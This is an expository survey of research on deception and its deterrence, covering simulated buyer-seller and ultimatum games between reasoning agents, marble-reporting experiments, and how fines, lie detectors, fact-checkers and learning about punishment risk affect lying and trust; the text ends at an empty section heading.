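Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) built up such simulations one level at a time in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. Their game has two computer agents, a buyer and a seller. The buyer's actions serve as messages, so the buyer is the sender and the seller is the receiver.

An apple and an orange are at opposite ends of a corridor. The distances to them add up to 10, and so do the values the buyer places on them. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it, gaining its value minus the distance. The seller sees this choice but doesn't know the values. It then sets prices, which also add up to 10, for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer must buy one of them. The seller earns the price of whichever fruit the buyer takes.

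The simplest buyer ignores the seller and usually takes the fruit that is worth more than the walk. The simplest seller assumes that it faces this buyer and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(values | choice) ∝ P(choice | values, distances) × P(values).

The seller starts by treating every value from 0 to 10 as equally likely. If the buyer walks 8 steps to an apple, it is probably worth at least 8 to the buyer, so the seller prices the next apple just below 8 and can be almost sure of selling it.

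A buyer at the next level plans around that inference. It scores each first choice by

value − distance + expected gain from the second purchase, at the prices this choice will lead to.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. (These illustrative figures leave out the random choices that Alon and colleagues' buyers occasionally make.) If the buyer takes the orange, she gains 0.5 but reveals that it is worth at least 9 to her. The seller then charges about 9 for the next orange, so she gains another 0.5. If she takes the apple, she loses 0.5, but the seller infers only that the apple is worth at least 1 to her. He prices both fruits at about 5, and she gains about 4.5 on the orange. She therefore gains about 4 in total by misleading the seller with the apple, compared with 1 by taking the orange.

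A more sophisticated seller expects this trick. It knows that the buyer will take a very close fruit whatever the values are, so it ignores that choice when setting prices. If the buyer walks past the near fruit to reach the far one, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer wants the far one.

Alon and colleagues added one more buyer, which planned around the sceptical seller but had little left to exploit. It could manage small deceptions when the fruits were about equally far away, and otherwise behaved much like the buyer that planned around the trusting seller.

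None of these agents received a reward for deceiving or being suspicious. Some earlier researchers had rewarded their agents directly for hiding their intentions, but here concealment was the most profitable way to shop.

### Measuring concealment and scepticism

Alon and colleagues measured how much a buyer hides by using mutual information, the average amount that the first choice reveals about the buyer's values. If the simplest buyer never made random choices and the fruits were equally far away, its choice would reveal one bit, because it would show which fruit was worth more than 5. With the apple 1 step away, the choice would reveal 0.47 bits, while a buyer that always took the apple would reveal nothing.

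They measured scepticism by how far the choice moves the seller's beliefs, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after:

D = Σ P(values | choice) log[P(values | choice)/P(values)].

A seller's beliefs shift by 2.32 bits if the seller becomes certain that the apple is worth at least 8, and by zero if the seller ignores the buyer's choice. A small shift indicates scepticism only if a trusting seller's beliefs would have shifted more. When the buyer takes an apple 1 step away, even a trusting seller's beliefs shift by only 0.15 bits, so the useful comparison is between two sellers who have seen the same choice.

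Mutual information has a different limitation, because it doesn't distinguish a poker face from a bluff. Both can hide a player's cards, but a bluff also leads the opponent to a particular wrong conclusion. Alon and colleagues therefore also compared how the buyer chooses with how the seller thinks the buyer chooses. The difference was large when a planning buyer met a trusting seller, and much smaller when the most sophisticated buyer met the sceptical seller.

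### Posing as a random player

The fruit market lasts for only one sale, so neither side can test the other over time. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses a repeated ultimatum game instead. In each of 12 rounds, the sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. Each offer also signals how much more the sender would give under pressure.

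| Agent | What it thinks it may be facing | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Random sender | Doesn't consider the receiver | Makes every possible offer equally often |
| Threshold sender | Doesn't consider the receiver | Starts at 0, offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance, and wants to keep at least 0.1 or 0.5 |
| Inferring receiver | A random sender or a threshold sender | Works out which it is and responds accordingly |
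| Planning sender | An inferring receiver | Poses as a random sender |
| Sceptical receiver | A planning sender or a random sender | Poses as a more demanding receiver |

The inferring receiver initially considers a random sender and each of the two threshold senders equally likely. If offers come in steps of 0.1, a random sender opens with 0 one time in eleven, while a threshold sender almost always does. By Alon and colleagues' formulas, an opening offer of 0 then lowers the probability that the sender is random from 33% to 4%, and an opening offer of 0.1 raises it to 99.9%.

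The receiver's best response depends heavily on this conclusion. Refusals make a threshold sender raise its offers, so in the simulations the receiver keeps refusing for about six rounds. Refusals have no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts anything above its own minimum, which is either 0 or 0.35.

A planning sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would be unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and stops resisting. The sender then makes the lowest offer the receiver will accept, round after round. The sender raises q, here the probability that the receiver will accept a poor offer, by appearing to be beyond the receiver's influence.

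A person would probably find it strange for a random player to make the same offer ten times in a row. The simulated receiver does not treat the repetition as unusual, because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other sequence of ten offers. It compares only the sender types included in its model, and a random sender still explains the offers better than a threshold sender does.

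The sceptical receiver knows about this trick and responds with its own. Even if it would accept almost anything, it refuses low offers as if its minimum were 0.35. This deceives the planning sender, and the one that wants to keep at least 0.5 raises its offers. The sender still earns more overall because it never has to offer more than 0.4, but its advantage shrinks.

### When deeper reasoning backfires

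Each of these agents assumes that its partner either sends at random or reasons exactly one level below it. Alon and colleagues illustrate the danger with a friend who doesn't wave back at you in the street. The friend may not have seen you, or may have decided to ignore you. With enough layers of reasoning, you could even conclude that the friend followed you there to upset you by ignoring you.

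In the simulations, the sceptical receiver took an average of five rounds to recognise a genuinely random sender, while the inferring receiver took two. A deceiver would also make random offers, so the sceptical receiver needed more evidence to rule out deception. Alon and colleagues propose that this kind of over-interpretation may help explain paranoia.

The sceptical receiver lost more money against threshold senders, which it no longer considered possible. A threshold sender opens with 0, and a deceiver posing as random would open higher, so the receiver concluded from the 0 that the sender really was random and accepted most of its poor offers. Since a threshold sender improves its offers only after a refusal, the receiver never saw evidence that it could have got more.

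The receiver therefore suffered its largest loss against a different partner from the one it wrongly suspected. It lost most when it was too passive, after wrongly deciding that nobody was trying to deceive it. Considering too few kinds of partner may have contributed more to this loss than the receiver's depth of reasoning. An equally sophisticated receiver that also considered threshold senders might have refused the poor offers. No people took part, so the link to paranoia is still a hypothesis.

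Alon and colleagues' sceptical receiver suspected a trick only when it expected senders to act precisely enough for odd offers to be deliberate. When the researchers made all the agents choose more erratically, the receiver attributed a random sender's offers to mistakes by a fairly generous one.

### How large a lie will pass

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, tested whether people anticipate a receiver's suspicion when deciding how much to exaggerate. Both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten, sees how many are red, and reports a number. The receiver then accepts or challenges the report.

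In one version, if the receiver accepts a report, the sender earns a point for each red marble reported and the receiver earns a point for each blue one. If the receiver challenges a lie, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If she challenges a true report, both score as if she had accepted it, but she also loses 5 points. The sender is exposed and penalized for every lie the receiver disbelieves, so r is 1 − q.

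Oey and colleagues told players to win by as many points as possible. Suppose the sender drew k red marbles and considers reporting a higher number, m, which the receiver would accept with probability q. The sender's expected lead is 2qm − 10 after the lie, and 2k − 10 after a true report that the receiver accepts. Lying is therefore better if

qm > k.

The table uses invented acceptance rates for a sender who has drawn four red marbles.

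| Red marbles reported | Probability of acceptance (q) | Report × q |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

Reporting 7 is the best of these lies because a smaller lie gains too little and a larger one fails too often. A sender who drew 8 should tell the truth.

Working out q for each report is difficult. The receiver should consider how often the box would produce the reported draw and how often a sender would falsely claim it. But the sender's choice of lie depends on what the receiver will challenge, so between opponents this reasoning can continue indefinitely.

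Oey and colleagues deal with this by starting from a receiver who challenges at random and adding one step of reasoning at a time. Each player then responds to a mixture of opponents who reason to different depths, so no player assumes that every opponent is exactly one step behind. The average depth in the mixture is a weak point because, as Oey and colleagues acknowledge, modellers usually fit it to human behaviour without checking it independently.

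They compared this model with three simpler ones. In one, everybody adds a small amount to the truth because larger lies make them uncomfortable. In another, some people never lie and the rest add a small amount. In the last, senders expect challenges to come at random, so they always tell the largest lie available.

Only the recursive model predicts that lies will depend on the mix of marbles in the box. Seven or more red marbles come up in 88% of draws when 80% of the marbles are red, but in fewer than 0.1% of draws when 20% are. A sender who considers what the receiver will suspect should therefore claim fewer red marbles when only 20% of the marbles are red.

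In the first experiment, 212 students played 100 rounds, alternating between the two roles, against a computer that they believed was another person. They saw the running score every five rounds but never found out whether a particular lie had worked, so they had little chance to learn q from experience. They lied less often when they had already drawn a favourable number. The table shows what they reported when they lied and the true number of red marbles was 5.

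| Red marbles in the box | Average lie when the sender earns points for red | Average lie when the sender earns points for blue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 |

The lies varied with the contents of the box, as the recursive model predicts. But some of these averages make little sense as deliberate lies. A sender who earns points for red and has drawn five red marbles would earn fewer points by reporting 4.80 than by telling the truth, and would risk a fine. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including slips, and estimated the averages from a straight line fitted to all the draws. When only 20% of the marbles are red, a draw of exactly five is rare. The figures are therefore better evidence that people responded to the box's contents than of how much they exaggerated.

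A student who typed a number that looked right for the box might produce the same pattern without thinking about the receiver. The second experiment, with 258 students, was designed to rule this out. The receiver could see only some of the marbles through a window, while the sender saw the whole box as well as the window. For example, the box might be 20% red and the marbles in the window 80% red. Senders adapted their lies to what the receiver believed, even when they knew the belief was wrong.

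Because this design varies what the partner knows, it gives better evidence of perspective-taking than the treasure hunt that van Tiel and colleagues used. It doesn't show that people reason through many levels, though, because a sender only has to consider what the receiver would find plausible.

Receivers also took the sender's motives into account. When half the marbles were red, the report they were most likely to accept was about 3.6 red marbles if the sender profited from red, and 6.6 if the sender profited from blue.

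### Misleading truths and empty ones

Suspicion can also change the kind of message a sender chooses. Oey and colleagues cite work by Ransom and colleagues and by Franke and colleagues, who found that senders generally prefer misleading to outright lying but turn to uninformative messages when the receiver is suspicious. Ransom and colleagues didn't allow lies, so their senders could deceive only by choosing which truth to tell.

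Mr. Johnson, the seller whose car has a failing oil pump, could truthfully say that it started on the first try this morning. A trusting buyer would take this as a good sign, but a suspicious one might wonder why he hadn't said that the engine was fine. If he mentions only that the car is blue, he gives the buyer much less to interpret.

In the running game, a vague message such as "it's either A or B" earns the sender 5 on average. Without punishment, this is never the best choice for a sender who knows whether q is above or below 1/2. Vagueness is useful when the receiver can work out which way the sender is slanting the message, because she could then use any slant to her advantage.

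### How many levels are worth the effort

Each further level of reasoning multiplies the computation required. Alon and colleagues estimate in their fruit-market paper that an agent at level k with M possible models of its partner has to solve M^k planning problems. With ten models, the agent has 10 problems to solve at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. They conclude that exact planning at high levels is infeasible in practice.

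The benefits of deeper reasoning also shrink, at least in that market, where scepticism left the most sophisticated buyer with few new ways to deceive. In the ultimatum game, deeper reasoning helped an agent that was one level above its actual partner, but hurt it when the partner was much simpler.

People probably don't reason very deeply either. Alon and colleagues cite Colin Camerer and colleagues' estimate that people reason 1.6 levels deep on average. Camerer's count starts from a player who chooses at random, whereas the simplest buyer in the fruit market already pursues its own interests, so the levels don't correspond exactly. An average can also hide large differences between people and between games. Still, the estimate fits the marble experiments, where one or two steps of reasoning would have been enough for what the senders did.

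### Noticing a deception without understanding it

A shallow reasoner can't work out what a deeper one is planning, but may still notice that something is wrong. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gave the inferring receiver from the ultimatum game two ways to notice this.

The receiver can check whether the offers look typical of any sender it knows about. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type of sender and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. A repetitive sequence compresses unusually well, so a long run of identical offers no longer passes as random.

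The other check compares the receiver's total earnings with the expected total from each type of sender. Over 12 rounds, a receiver who accepted everything from a random sender would earn 6 on average. If every offer is 0.1, it earns 1.2, which is more than four standard deviations below that average. The receiver can then conclude that the sender probably isn't random, even without knowing why the offers are so low.

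The receiver rules out any type of sender that fails either check, and the exclusion lasts for the rest of the game. If no type is left, the receiver refuses every further offer, which costs the receiver money but ends the sender's profits. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead assumes the opponent will do as much harm as it can and plays as safely as possible.

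This threat restrains the planning sender because the sender can simulate the receiver and predict the refusal. For such a sender, r now depends on how greedy and repetitive its offers are. A sender that couldn't reason about the receiver would not be deterred, and would learn of the punishment only when it came. The threat also has to be credible. Alon and colleagues built it into the receiver, but a person who noticed a deception might still accept a small offer because it was better than nothing.

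In the simulations, planning senders still posed as random, but they varied their offers and gave away more. One pair of settings cut the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%, but the receiver didn't always earn more. Against a sender that wanted to keep only 0.1, the best settings raised the receiver's average from 0.1 to 0.2 per round. Against one that wanted to keep 0.5, most settings left the receiver with less than 0.1, because the game broke down early and both sides lost.

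The checks also lead the receiver to punish innocent senders. Even at the loosest settings, the receiver treats only the middle 80% of simulated earnings as normal, so a genuinely random sender would fall outside that range about one time in five at each check. The receiver checks every round and never reconsiders a type it has ruled out. The probability of a false alarm stayed below one half at the loosest settings but came close to 1 at the strictest. Even loose checks reduced the receiver's earnings with a random sender from about 0.5 to 0.4 per round.

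No settings worked best against all three kinds of sender. A receiver who can't tell them apart has to decide how suspicious to be before knowing whether the sender can be deterred.

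## What punishment does to lying and to trust

A receiver who punishes the sender by refusing every further offer also gives up money herself. Other sanctions cost her less, or someone else pays for them.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | When it comes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fine | A rule or a machine | As soon as someone detects the lie | The sender |
| Retaliation | The deceived partner | After the partner discovers the lie | The sender and the partner |
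| Third-party punishment | A court, regulator or bystander | After an investigation, perhaps years later | The sender and the third party |
| End of the relationship | The deceived partner | From the next round on | Both, if both were gaining from it |

With an automatic fine, r equals the detection rate. Retaliation is less certain because the partner has to give something up to retaliate, and doing so doesn't undo the lie. In Brandts and Charness's experiment, for example, receivers had to pay to punish a sender. A selfish partner who will never meet the sender again has no reason to retaliate, so r depends on how angry she is. A third party may be more willing to act, but first has to hear about the lie and prove it.

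When a partner punishes a lie by ending the relationship, F is what the sender would still have earned from it. A car dealer who makes 2 on each honest sale and expects to sell the same buyer four more cars has an F of 8. F shrinks with every sale and is zero at the last one. In the running game, this sanction can't keep a sender honest, because a sender who always tells the truth to a trusting receiver earns nothing and so loses nothing when the relationship ends.

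### Larger fines raise trust before they reduce lying

In the running game, the sender should lie when q is above 1/2 + (rF + c)/(2H). For a sender whose q never changes, a larger fine can only discourage lying. But receivers also react to how often senders lie. If a new fine makes lying unprofitable at the current level of trust, senders switch to telling the truth. Receivers then do better by following every message, and their increased trust makes lying profitable again.

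In equilibrium, a fine works like a lying cost common to all senders. The receiver is still indifferent only when half of all messages are lies, because she neither pays nor receives the fine. The sender is indifferent when q equals the threshold, and the fine raises that threshold. So as long as rF + c is below H, a larger fine increases trust but leaves lying at one half.

The table shows this for a stake of 10, a punishment risk of 0.25 and no guilt.

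| Fine (F) | Expected fine (rF) | Messages that are lies | Messages the receiver follows | Sender's average payoff | Receiver gets the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 75% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 36 | 9 | 50% | 95% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 44 | 11 | None | 100% | 0 | 100% |

At a fine of 40, the expected fine equals the stake, and honesty with full trust becomes an equilibrium. Above 40 it is the only equilibrium, because the sender then earns more by telling the truth, whatever the receiver does. Below 40, the fine raises trust without reducing lying, so a regulator who measured only trust would think the fine had succeeded. The receiver gains nothing from her extra trust, because half of what she believes is still false.

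This result depends on several assumptions, some more than others. If one option is more likely than the other to be better, the rate of lying changes but still doesn't depend on the fine. Suppose A is better 70% of the time. The receiver would choose A without any advice, so she always believes "A", and she believes "B" with probability (rF + c)/H. Senders lie 30% of the time at any positive fine too small to stop lying altogether.

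The assumption that r is fixed matters more. Suppose instead that only lies the receiver disbelieves can be fined, and that half of them are. A fully trusting receiver then never triggers a fine, so even a fine of 200 leaves the rate of lying at one half, with q at 0.917.

The receiver may also fail to respond optimally. When 60% of receivers take messages literally and there is no fine, the sender always lies. An expected fine of 3 raises the threshold to 0.65, above the 0.60 that literal receivers provide by themselves. Sophisticated receivers then follow 12.5% of messages, and the sender lies only half the time, so literal receivers get the better option half the time instead of never. A modest fine can help naive receivers a good deal, even though it would not help a population of sophisticated ones.

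Senders differ in how much they dislike lying, so lying falls more gradually as the expected fine rises. If this dislike, c, is spread evenly between 0 and 8, the rate of lying stays at one half until the expected fine reaches 6, then falls to a quarter at 8 and to zero at 10.

Trust also takes time to adjust. When senders learn of a new fine, receivers still trust them as much as they did before, so lying should fall at first and recover later as receivers adjust. A short experiment might end before the recovery.

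### Catching the lie before it works

The fines above come too late to help the receiver. If she learns that a message is false before she acts, the lie fails. Suppose a detector catches a share p of lies, never flags a true message, and triggers no fine. In the running game, receivers then follow a share 1/(2 − p) of the messages the detector lets through, and senders lie at the same rate. With p at 0.5, senders lie in 67% of rounds, up from 50%, but the receiver also gets the better option 67% of the time. Senders lie more because the detector makes the messages it lets through more believable, and they keep adding lies until those messages are no more believable than they would be without it.

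Detection of this kind also makes fines more effective. If the detector catches a quarter of lies before the receiver acts, a fine of 30 is enough to keep the sender honest, compared with 40 when the fine comes afterwards.

Where interests partly agree, a weak lie detector may be enough without any fine. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) adds such a detector to the standard game, in which the state is a number (here between 0 and 1) and the sender wants an action that is higher than the state by b. Each player loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action that player wanted.

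Take b = 0.1 and a true state of 0.4. A sender who reports 0.4 gets an action of 0.4 and loses 0.01. A sender who claims 0.5, and escapes detection, gets exactly the desired action. But if the detector catches the lie, the receiver chooses 0, and the sender loses 0.25. A detection rate of 5% already makes the expected loss from lying 0.0125, so the truth is better. In general, complete honesty can be an equilibrium when b is at most 1/4 and

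1/2 − ½√(1 − 16b²) ≤ p ≤ 1/2 + ½√(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²).

For b = 0.1, this range runs from about 4% to 98%. For b = 0.2, it runs from 20% to 87%.

Honesty fails just above the upper limit because some senders would profit from getting caught. Suppose the detection rate is 99% and the receiver responds to an exposed claim of 0.1 by choosing 1. A sender whose true state is 0.9 wants an action of 1 and can get it 99% of the time by claiming 0.1. Any other response would suit some other sender. Honesty becomes possible again only when detection is certain.

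Vague language removes this problem. If senders can say "at least 0.1", a sender at 0.9 who says this is telling the truth, so the detector does not flag the message. Balbuzanov shows that honesty is then possible at every detection rate above the lower limit. He adds that a receiver might be able to tell an obvious lie, meant to be exposed, from one meant to deceive, and that this would have a similar effect.

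The threat that keeps these senders honest is rather artificial. A receiver who catches someone falsely claiming 0.5 assumes that the true state is 0, although a sender at 0.4 has a more obvious motive for that lie. The theory allows the assumption because nobody lies in the honest equilibrium, so the receiver has no experience to contradict it. Less informative equilibria also exist at the same detection rates, including one in which senders with high values tell the truth and those with low values all send the same message.

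### Senders who adapt to the fact-checkers

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) consider a sender who wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth is, and who commits in advance to a rule for when to lie. The players also have no common interest in an earlier model by Dziuda and Salas, but there the sender chooses a message after learning the facts. Games like that have many equilibria, which makes it hard to determine the effect of better detection, and Dziuda and Salas had to restrict the receiver's beliefs to single one out.

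In the paper's example, politicians always want war, and voters want it only when it is good for them. Suppose war would be good for voters 30% of the time, and they support it when they think it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without fact-checkers, politicians can call 43% of bad wars good and get a war 60% of the time. If fact-checkers expose a fifth of lies, politicians call 54% of bad wars good and still get a war 60% of the time. Voters gain nothing from fact-checking until it exposes more than 57% of lies, by which point politicians are lying about every bad war.

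Beyond that point, the politicians start to lie about good wars too, because doing so gets them war more often. At a detection rate of 80%, their best rule is to say "war is bad" in 56% of the cases where it is good. Voters who hear "war is bad" and see no correction from the fact-checkers then think war is equally likely to be good or bad, and support it. The politicians get their war 47% of the time, compared with 44% if they told the truth about good wars. Better detection now helps voters, but less than it would if the politicians did not adapt.

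Most politicians cannot really bind themselves to a rate of lying. Min and Ederer also consider senders whose commitment holds only with some probability, and find that better detection can then leave the receiver worse off. In the running game, where the sender cannot commit, better detection always helps the receiver. Whether a detector is useful therefore depends on details of the game that would be hard for an outsider to observe.

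These detectors are also free to use, whereas Sadakane and Tam model a receiver who has to pay for lie detection. When she has to pay, a larger fine can reduce checking without reducing lying. In a version of the running game, suppose the receiver loses 10 by taking the worse option and can pay 2 to check a message before acting. Every lie she checks brings a fine, and c is zero. In equilibrium, senders lie 20% of the time whether the fine is 8 or 20, because at that rate a check saves her 2 on average, which is what it costs. She checks with probability H/(H + F), which is 56% for a fine of 8 and 33% for a fine of 20.

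Here a larger fine reduces vigilance instead of raising trust in lies, and the amount of lying again stays the same. Cheaper checks do reduce lying, which falls to 10% if a check costs 1 instead of 2.

The prospect of a check may also change what liars say. *Lie detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) analyses an interview method based on the observation that truth-tellers give precise details, while liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. In its model, an investigator can pay to verify a suspect's statement, and verification is more reliable when the statement is more detailed. If the investigator convicts a suspect who made a false statement, the suspect receives an extra penalty for obstruction.

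*Vague lies and lax standards of proof* reaches a similar conclusion about sellers. In its model, an authority can investigate and punish a seller for misleading consumers, and in equilibrium bigger lies are also vaguer. In Balbuzanov's game, vague statements make it easier to keep senders honest, but there the detector works equally well on vague and precise claims. When vagueness makes a lie harder to prove, it lowers r, and heavier penalties may partly lead to vaguer lies.

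### Disapproval and the fear of detection

In *Understanding Dishonest Behavior*, Hu (2022) cites experiments by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz and by Khalmetski and colleagues as evidence that monetary sanctions limit lying. Hu's own experiment tested whether words could limit it too. In each of 18 rounds, a sender saw a die roll and reported a number to a receiver. If the experimenter chose that round for payment, the sender earned an extra dollar for every point reported. The receiver had a 75% chance of $4 after a true report and a 25% chance after a false one, so she could suspect a lie but never prove it.

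Some of the 218 pairs stayed together throughout, while other senders met a new receiver each round. In half the conditions, the receiver had to answer each report with either thanks for the sender's honesty or the message "It is not good to be a liar!" The table shows how often senders lied.

| | New receiver each round | Same receiver throughout |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 59% | 46% |
| Feedback | 47% | 41% |

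Without feedback, keeping the same receiver reduced lying by 13 percentage points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gap narrowed sharply in the last few rounds, as would be expected if senders were protecting a reputation that would soon stop mattering. Feedback reduced lying to strangers by a similar amount, though the evidence is weaker. Combining feedback with a fixed receiver did not reduce lying significantly more than feedback alone. Hu suggests that both reduce lying because senders care how they look to the receiver.

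The receiver in this experiment makes no decision based on the report, so her trust can't rise and make lying more attractive again, as it can in the equilibrium argument about fines. The experiment therefore measures how disapproval affects a sender when q is irrelevant. The effect might be smaller in a game where receivers respond.

Hu concludes that the prospect of feedback deters people from lying more than the experience of it. In the first round, before anyone had received feedback, 37% of senders who expected it lied, compared with 48% of those who did not. That difference is suggestive but not statistically significant by itself. Receiving feedback clearly changed behavior only among honest senders whom the receiver called liars. They became three times as likely to lie as honest senders whom the receiver had thanked.

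False accusations are hard to avoid with such weak evidence. A receiver who accused her sender whenever she earned nothing would accuse a quarter of the honest senders. False punishment also weakens deterrence for a purely selfish sender. If honest senders are punished with probability f, the threshold depends on (r − f)F instead of rF, because a sender who tells the truth may still be fined. Hu's result suggests that an unjust accusation may also reduce c.

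Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013), in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, studied the expectation of detection more directly. They asked 19 people to "steal" either earphones or a memory stick from an office, then questioned them in a brain scanner. Participants believed they could keep the object if the interrogator couldn't tell whether they had taken it. They also believed that a lie detector was on for only half of each session, but the device was fake. The analysis covers 17 people, because one confessed early and another fell asleep.

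Twelve of the 17 participants said that lying was easier with the detector off. Participants answered no more slowly with it on, but eight had tried tricks to avoid detection, such as controlling their breathing or delaying true answers, which could have hidden a difference. False answers produced more activity than true ones in the left temporal pole and in part of the right hippocampus and its surroundings, but only when participants thought the detector was on. Sip and colleagues think this may reflect the effort of reconciling a lie with what the person remembers doing. The amygdala, which is involved in emotion, was more active during lies whether the detector was on or off.

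If that interpretation is right, r and c are not independent. A liar who expects to be tested has to work harder at the lie, so expecting detection raises c even if no sanction follows. The evidence is thin because the sample was small and the statistical test was lenient. The experiment also can't show whether fear of detection reduces lying, because the questions were designed to make everyone lie and Sip and colleagues report no rate of lying.

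### Deceivers and interrogators in a public-goods game

In *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), agents have to do the punishing themselves, whereas somebody else set up the sanctions in the work discussed so far. Groups of five, drawn from a population of 100, play a public-goods game. Contributors each pay 1 into a pool, and the game triples the total and divides it among all participants, including those who paid nothing. Some agents, called loners, stay out and take a small fixed payoff.

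Defectors openly pay nothing. Deceivers also pay nothing but pretend to contribute, so ordinary punishers leave them alone. Only interrogators can expose them. Pretending has a cost:

cost = (agents to fool) × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill) + (interrogators) × (1 − skill) × (fine).

The first part represents mental effort, and the second represents the evidence that deceivers leak to interrogators. Trust here is the share of the population that isn't openly defecting. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally try one at random, without estimating q or r.

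Sarkadi and colleagues compared six combinations of strategies. Peer-punishers pay for each defector they punish, while pool-punishers pay a fixed amount in advance, like a contribution to a police force. The table shows average shares of the population when agents always copy the better strategy. "Contributors" include punishers and interrogators, and the remaining agents are loners.

| Who does the policing | Contributors | Open defectors | Deceivers |
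|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, in a game without deceivers | Over 99% | Almost none | – |
| Both kinds of punisher | 20% | 32% | 29% |
| Pool-punishers and separate interrogators | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| Peer-punishers and separate interrogators | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| Interrogators who are also pool-punishers | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Interrogators who are also peer-punishers | 77% | 10% | 6% |

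Punishment had kept cooperation almost perfect, but deceivers destroyed it. Adding separate interrogators reduced deception somewhat, but open defection replaced it. Cooperation recovered only when the same agents both interrogated and punished individual offenders.

Sarkadi and colleagues take this as support for decentralised policing, but the payoffs in the model offer a narrower explanation. Agents who combine interrogation with peer-punishment lose payoff for punishing only when there are defectors, and for questioning only when there are ordinary contributors or deceivers. Once nearly everyone is of this type, they lose almost nothing by policing. Pool-punishers lose 0.7 in every game, even when there is nobody to punish. The cooperative outcome is also strange, because 74% of agents are police and only 3% are ordinary contributors.

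The result depends on how strongly agents imitate success. When imitation was weaker, only 28% of the population contributed and 49% free-rode, even with the same hybrid agents. The result also depends on the deceivers' skill, which Sarkadi and colleagues set at 0.5. As skill approaches 1, both costs of pretending disappear, and deceivers take over even against the hybrids that had succeeded before.

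Raising the fine for deception reduced the number of deceivers in every game with interrogators, but contributions rose only where the same agents punished both kinds of free-rider. When interrogators were also pool-punishers, the fine began to help only above 800, which is 800 times the cost of a contribution.

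## How a sender learns the risk of punishment

A fine deters a sender only to the extent that the sender expects to pay it, and the risk of punishment, r, is harder to learn than the receiver's credulity, q. The receiver reacts to every message, so the sender learns as much about q from true messages as from false ones. But unless honest people are also punished by mistake, the sender can learn about r only by lying and seeing what happens, or by watching what happens to other liars.

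### One punished lie can be enough

Suppose the stake in the running game is 10, the fine is 8, and the sender feels no guilt and already knows that q is 0.65. A lie earns 3 − 8r more than the truth on average, so the sender earns more by lying if r is below 0.375. The sender estimates r by the same counting rule as q, starting from Beta(1,3). Each punished lie adds 1 to the first number, and each unpunished lie adds 1 to the second. The first estimate is 0.25, so the sender lies.

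If that lie brings a fine, the sender's estimate of the risk rises to 0.40 and the sender switches to telling the truth. True messages provide no further evidence about the risk, so the estimate stays at 0.40 for the rest of the game. If the true risk is 0.25, the sender gives up 1 per round on average and never finds out that the estimate is too high.

The table compares two senders who would each have met one fine in four lies.

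| Lies told | Estimate if the first lie is fined | Estimate if the fourth lie is fined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40, so the sender stops | 0.20 |
| 2 | | 0.17 |
| 3 | | 0.14 |
| 4 | | 0.25, so the sender carries on |

The counting rule does not account for the order of the evidence, but order matters because a sender who is fined early stops lying and collects no more evidence. When the true risk is 0.25, a quarter of senders who start from Beta(1,3) stop after their first lie, and about 43% in total eventually stop.

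Unpunished lies lower the sender's estimate of r and encourage more lying, but an estimate that is too low tends to correct itself because further lies bring fines. Suppose the true risk is 0.5, so that the sender loses 1 per lie on average. A sender who starts from Beta(1,3) is certain to stop lying eventually, after about six lies on average. An overestimate of r, by contrast, can last forever.

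Fines do not always come promptly. Henry Blodget was fined only after years of inflated stock ratings. A sender who counts a lie as safe as soon as the receiver acts on it will underestimate the risk of punishment, r, until the penalty arrives.

### Lying in order to find out

Stopping at r = 0.40 makes sense only if the sender ignores later rounds. One more lie would earn 0.2 less than the truth on average, but the sender estimates a 60% chance that it would go unpunished. That outcome would lower r to 0.33 and make each later lie worth 0.33 more than the truth. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 for each later round (60% of 0.33). With ten rounds left after the extra lie, its total expected gain is at least 1.8 after subtracting the initial loss of 0.2.

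A second fine makes further tests much less attractive. The estimated risk of punishment is then 0.50, and the sender would need three unpunished lies in a row before lying looked profitable again. The chance of that is 18%, and the sender loses 1.2 on average in the attempt. If the sender planned to give up at the first fine, the attempt would be worthwhile only with at least 21 rounds left after the three lies. So even a sender who plans ahead may give up on lying after an unlucky start.

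A sender might have less to lose by testing the risk with a small lie, but the result applies to large lies only if both are equally likely to be punished. Watching other people carries no risk of punishment, though fines make news more often than successful lies do. A sender who hears of five fines and guesses that people told 20 lies will estimate r at 0.25. If people actually told 100 lies, r was 0.05.

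The sender may also not know the size of the penalty. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Playing without a rulebook*, considers how to enforce the law when people learn the penalty only by committing the crime. If the fine is always the same, a sender learns F from one punishment but needs many lies to estimate r. But someone who greatly overestimates the fine may never commit a first offence, and so never discover the mistake.

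### What offenders learn from an arrest

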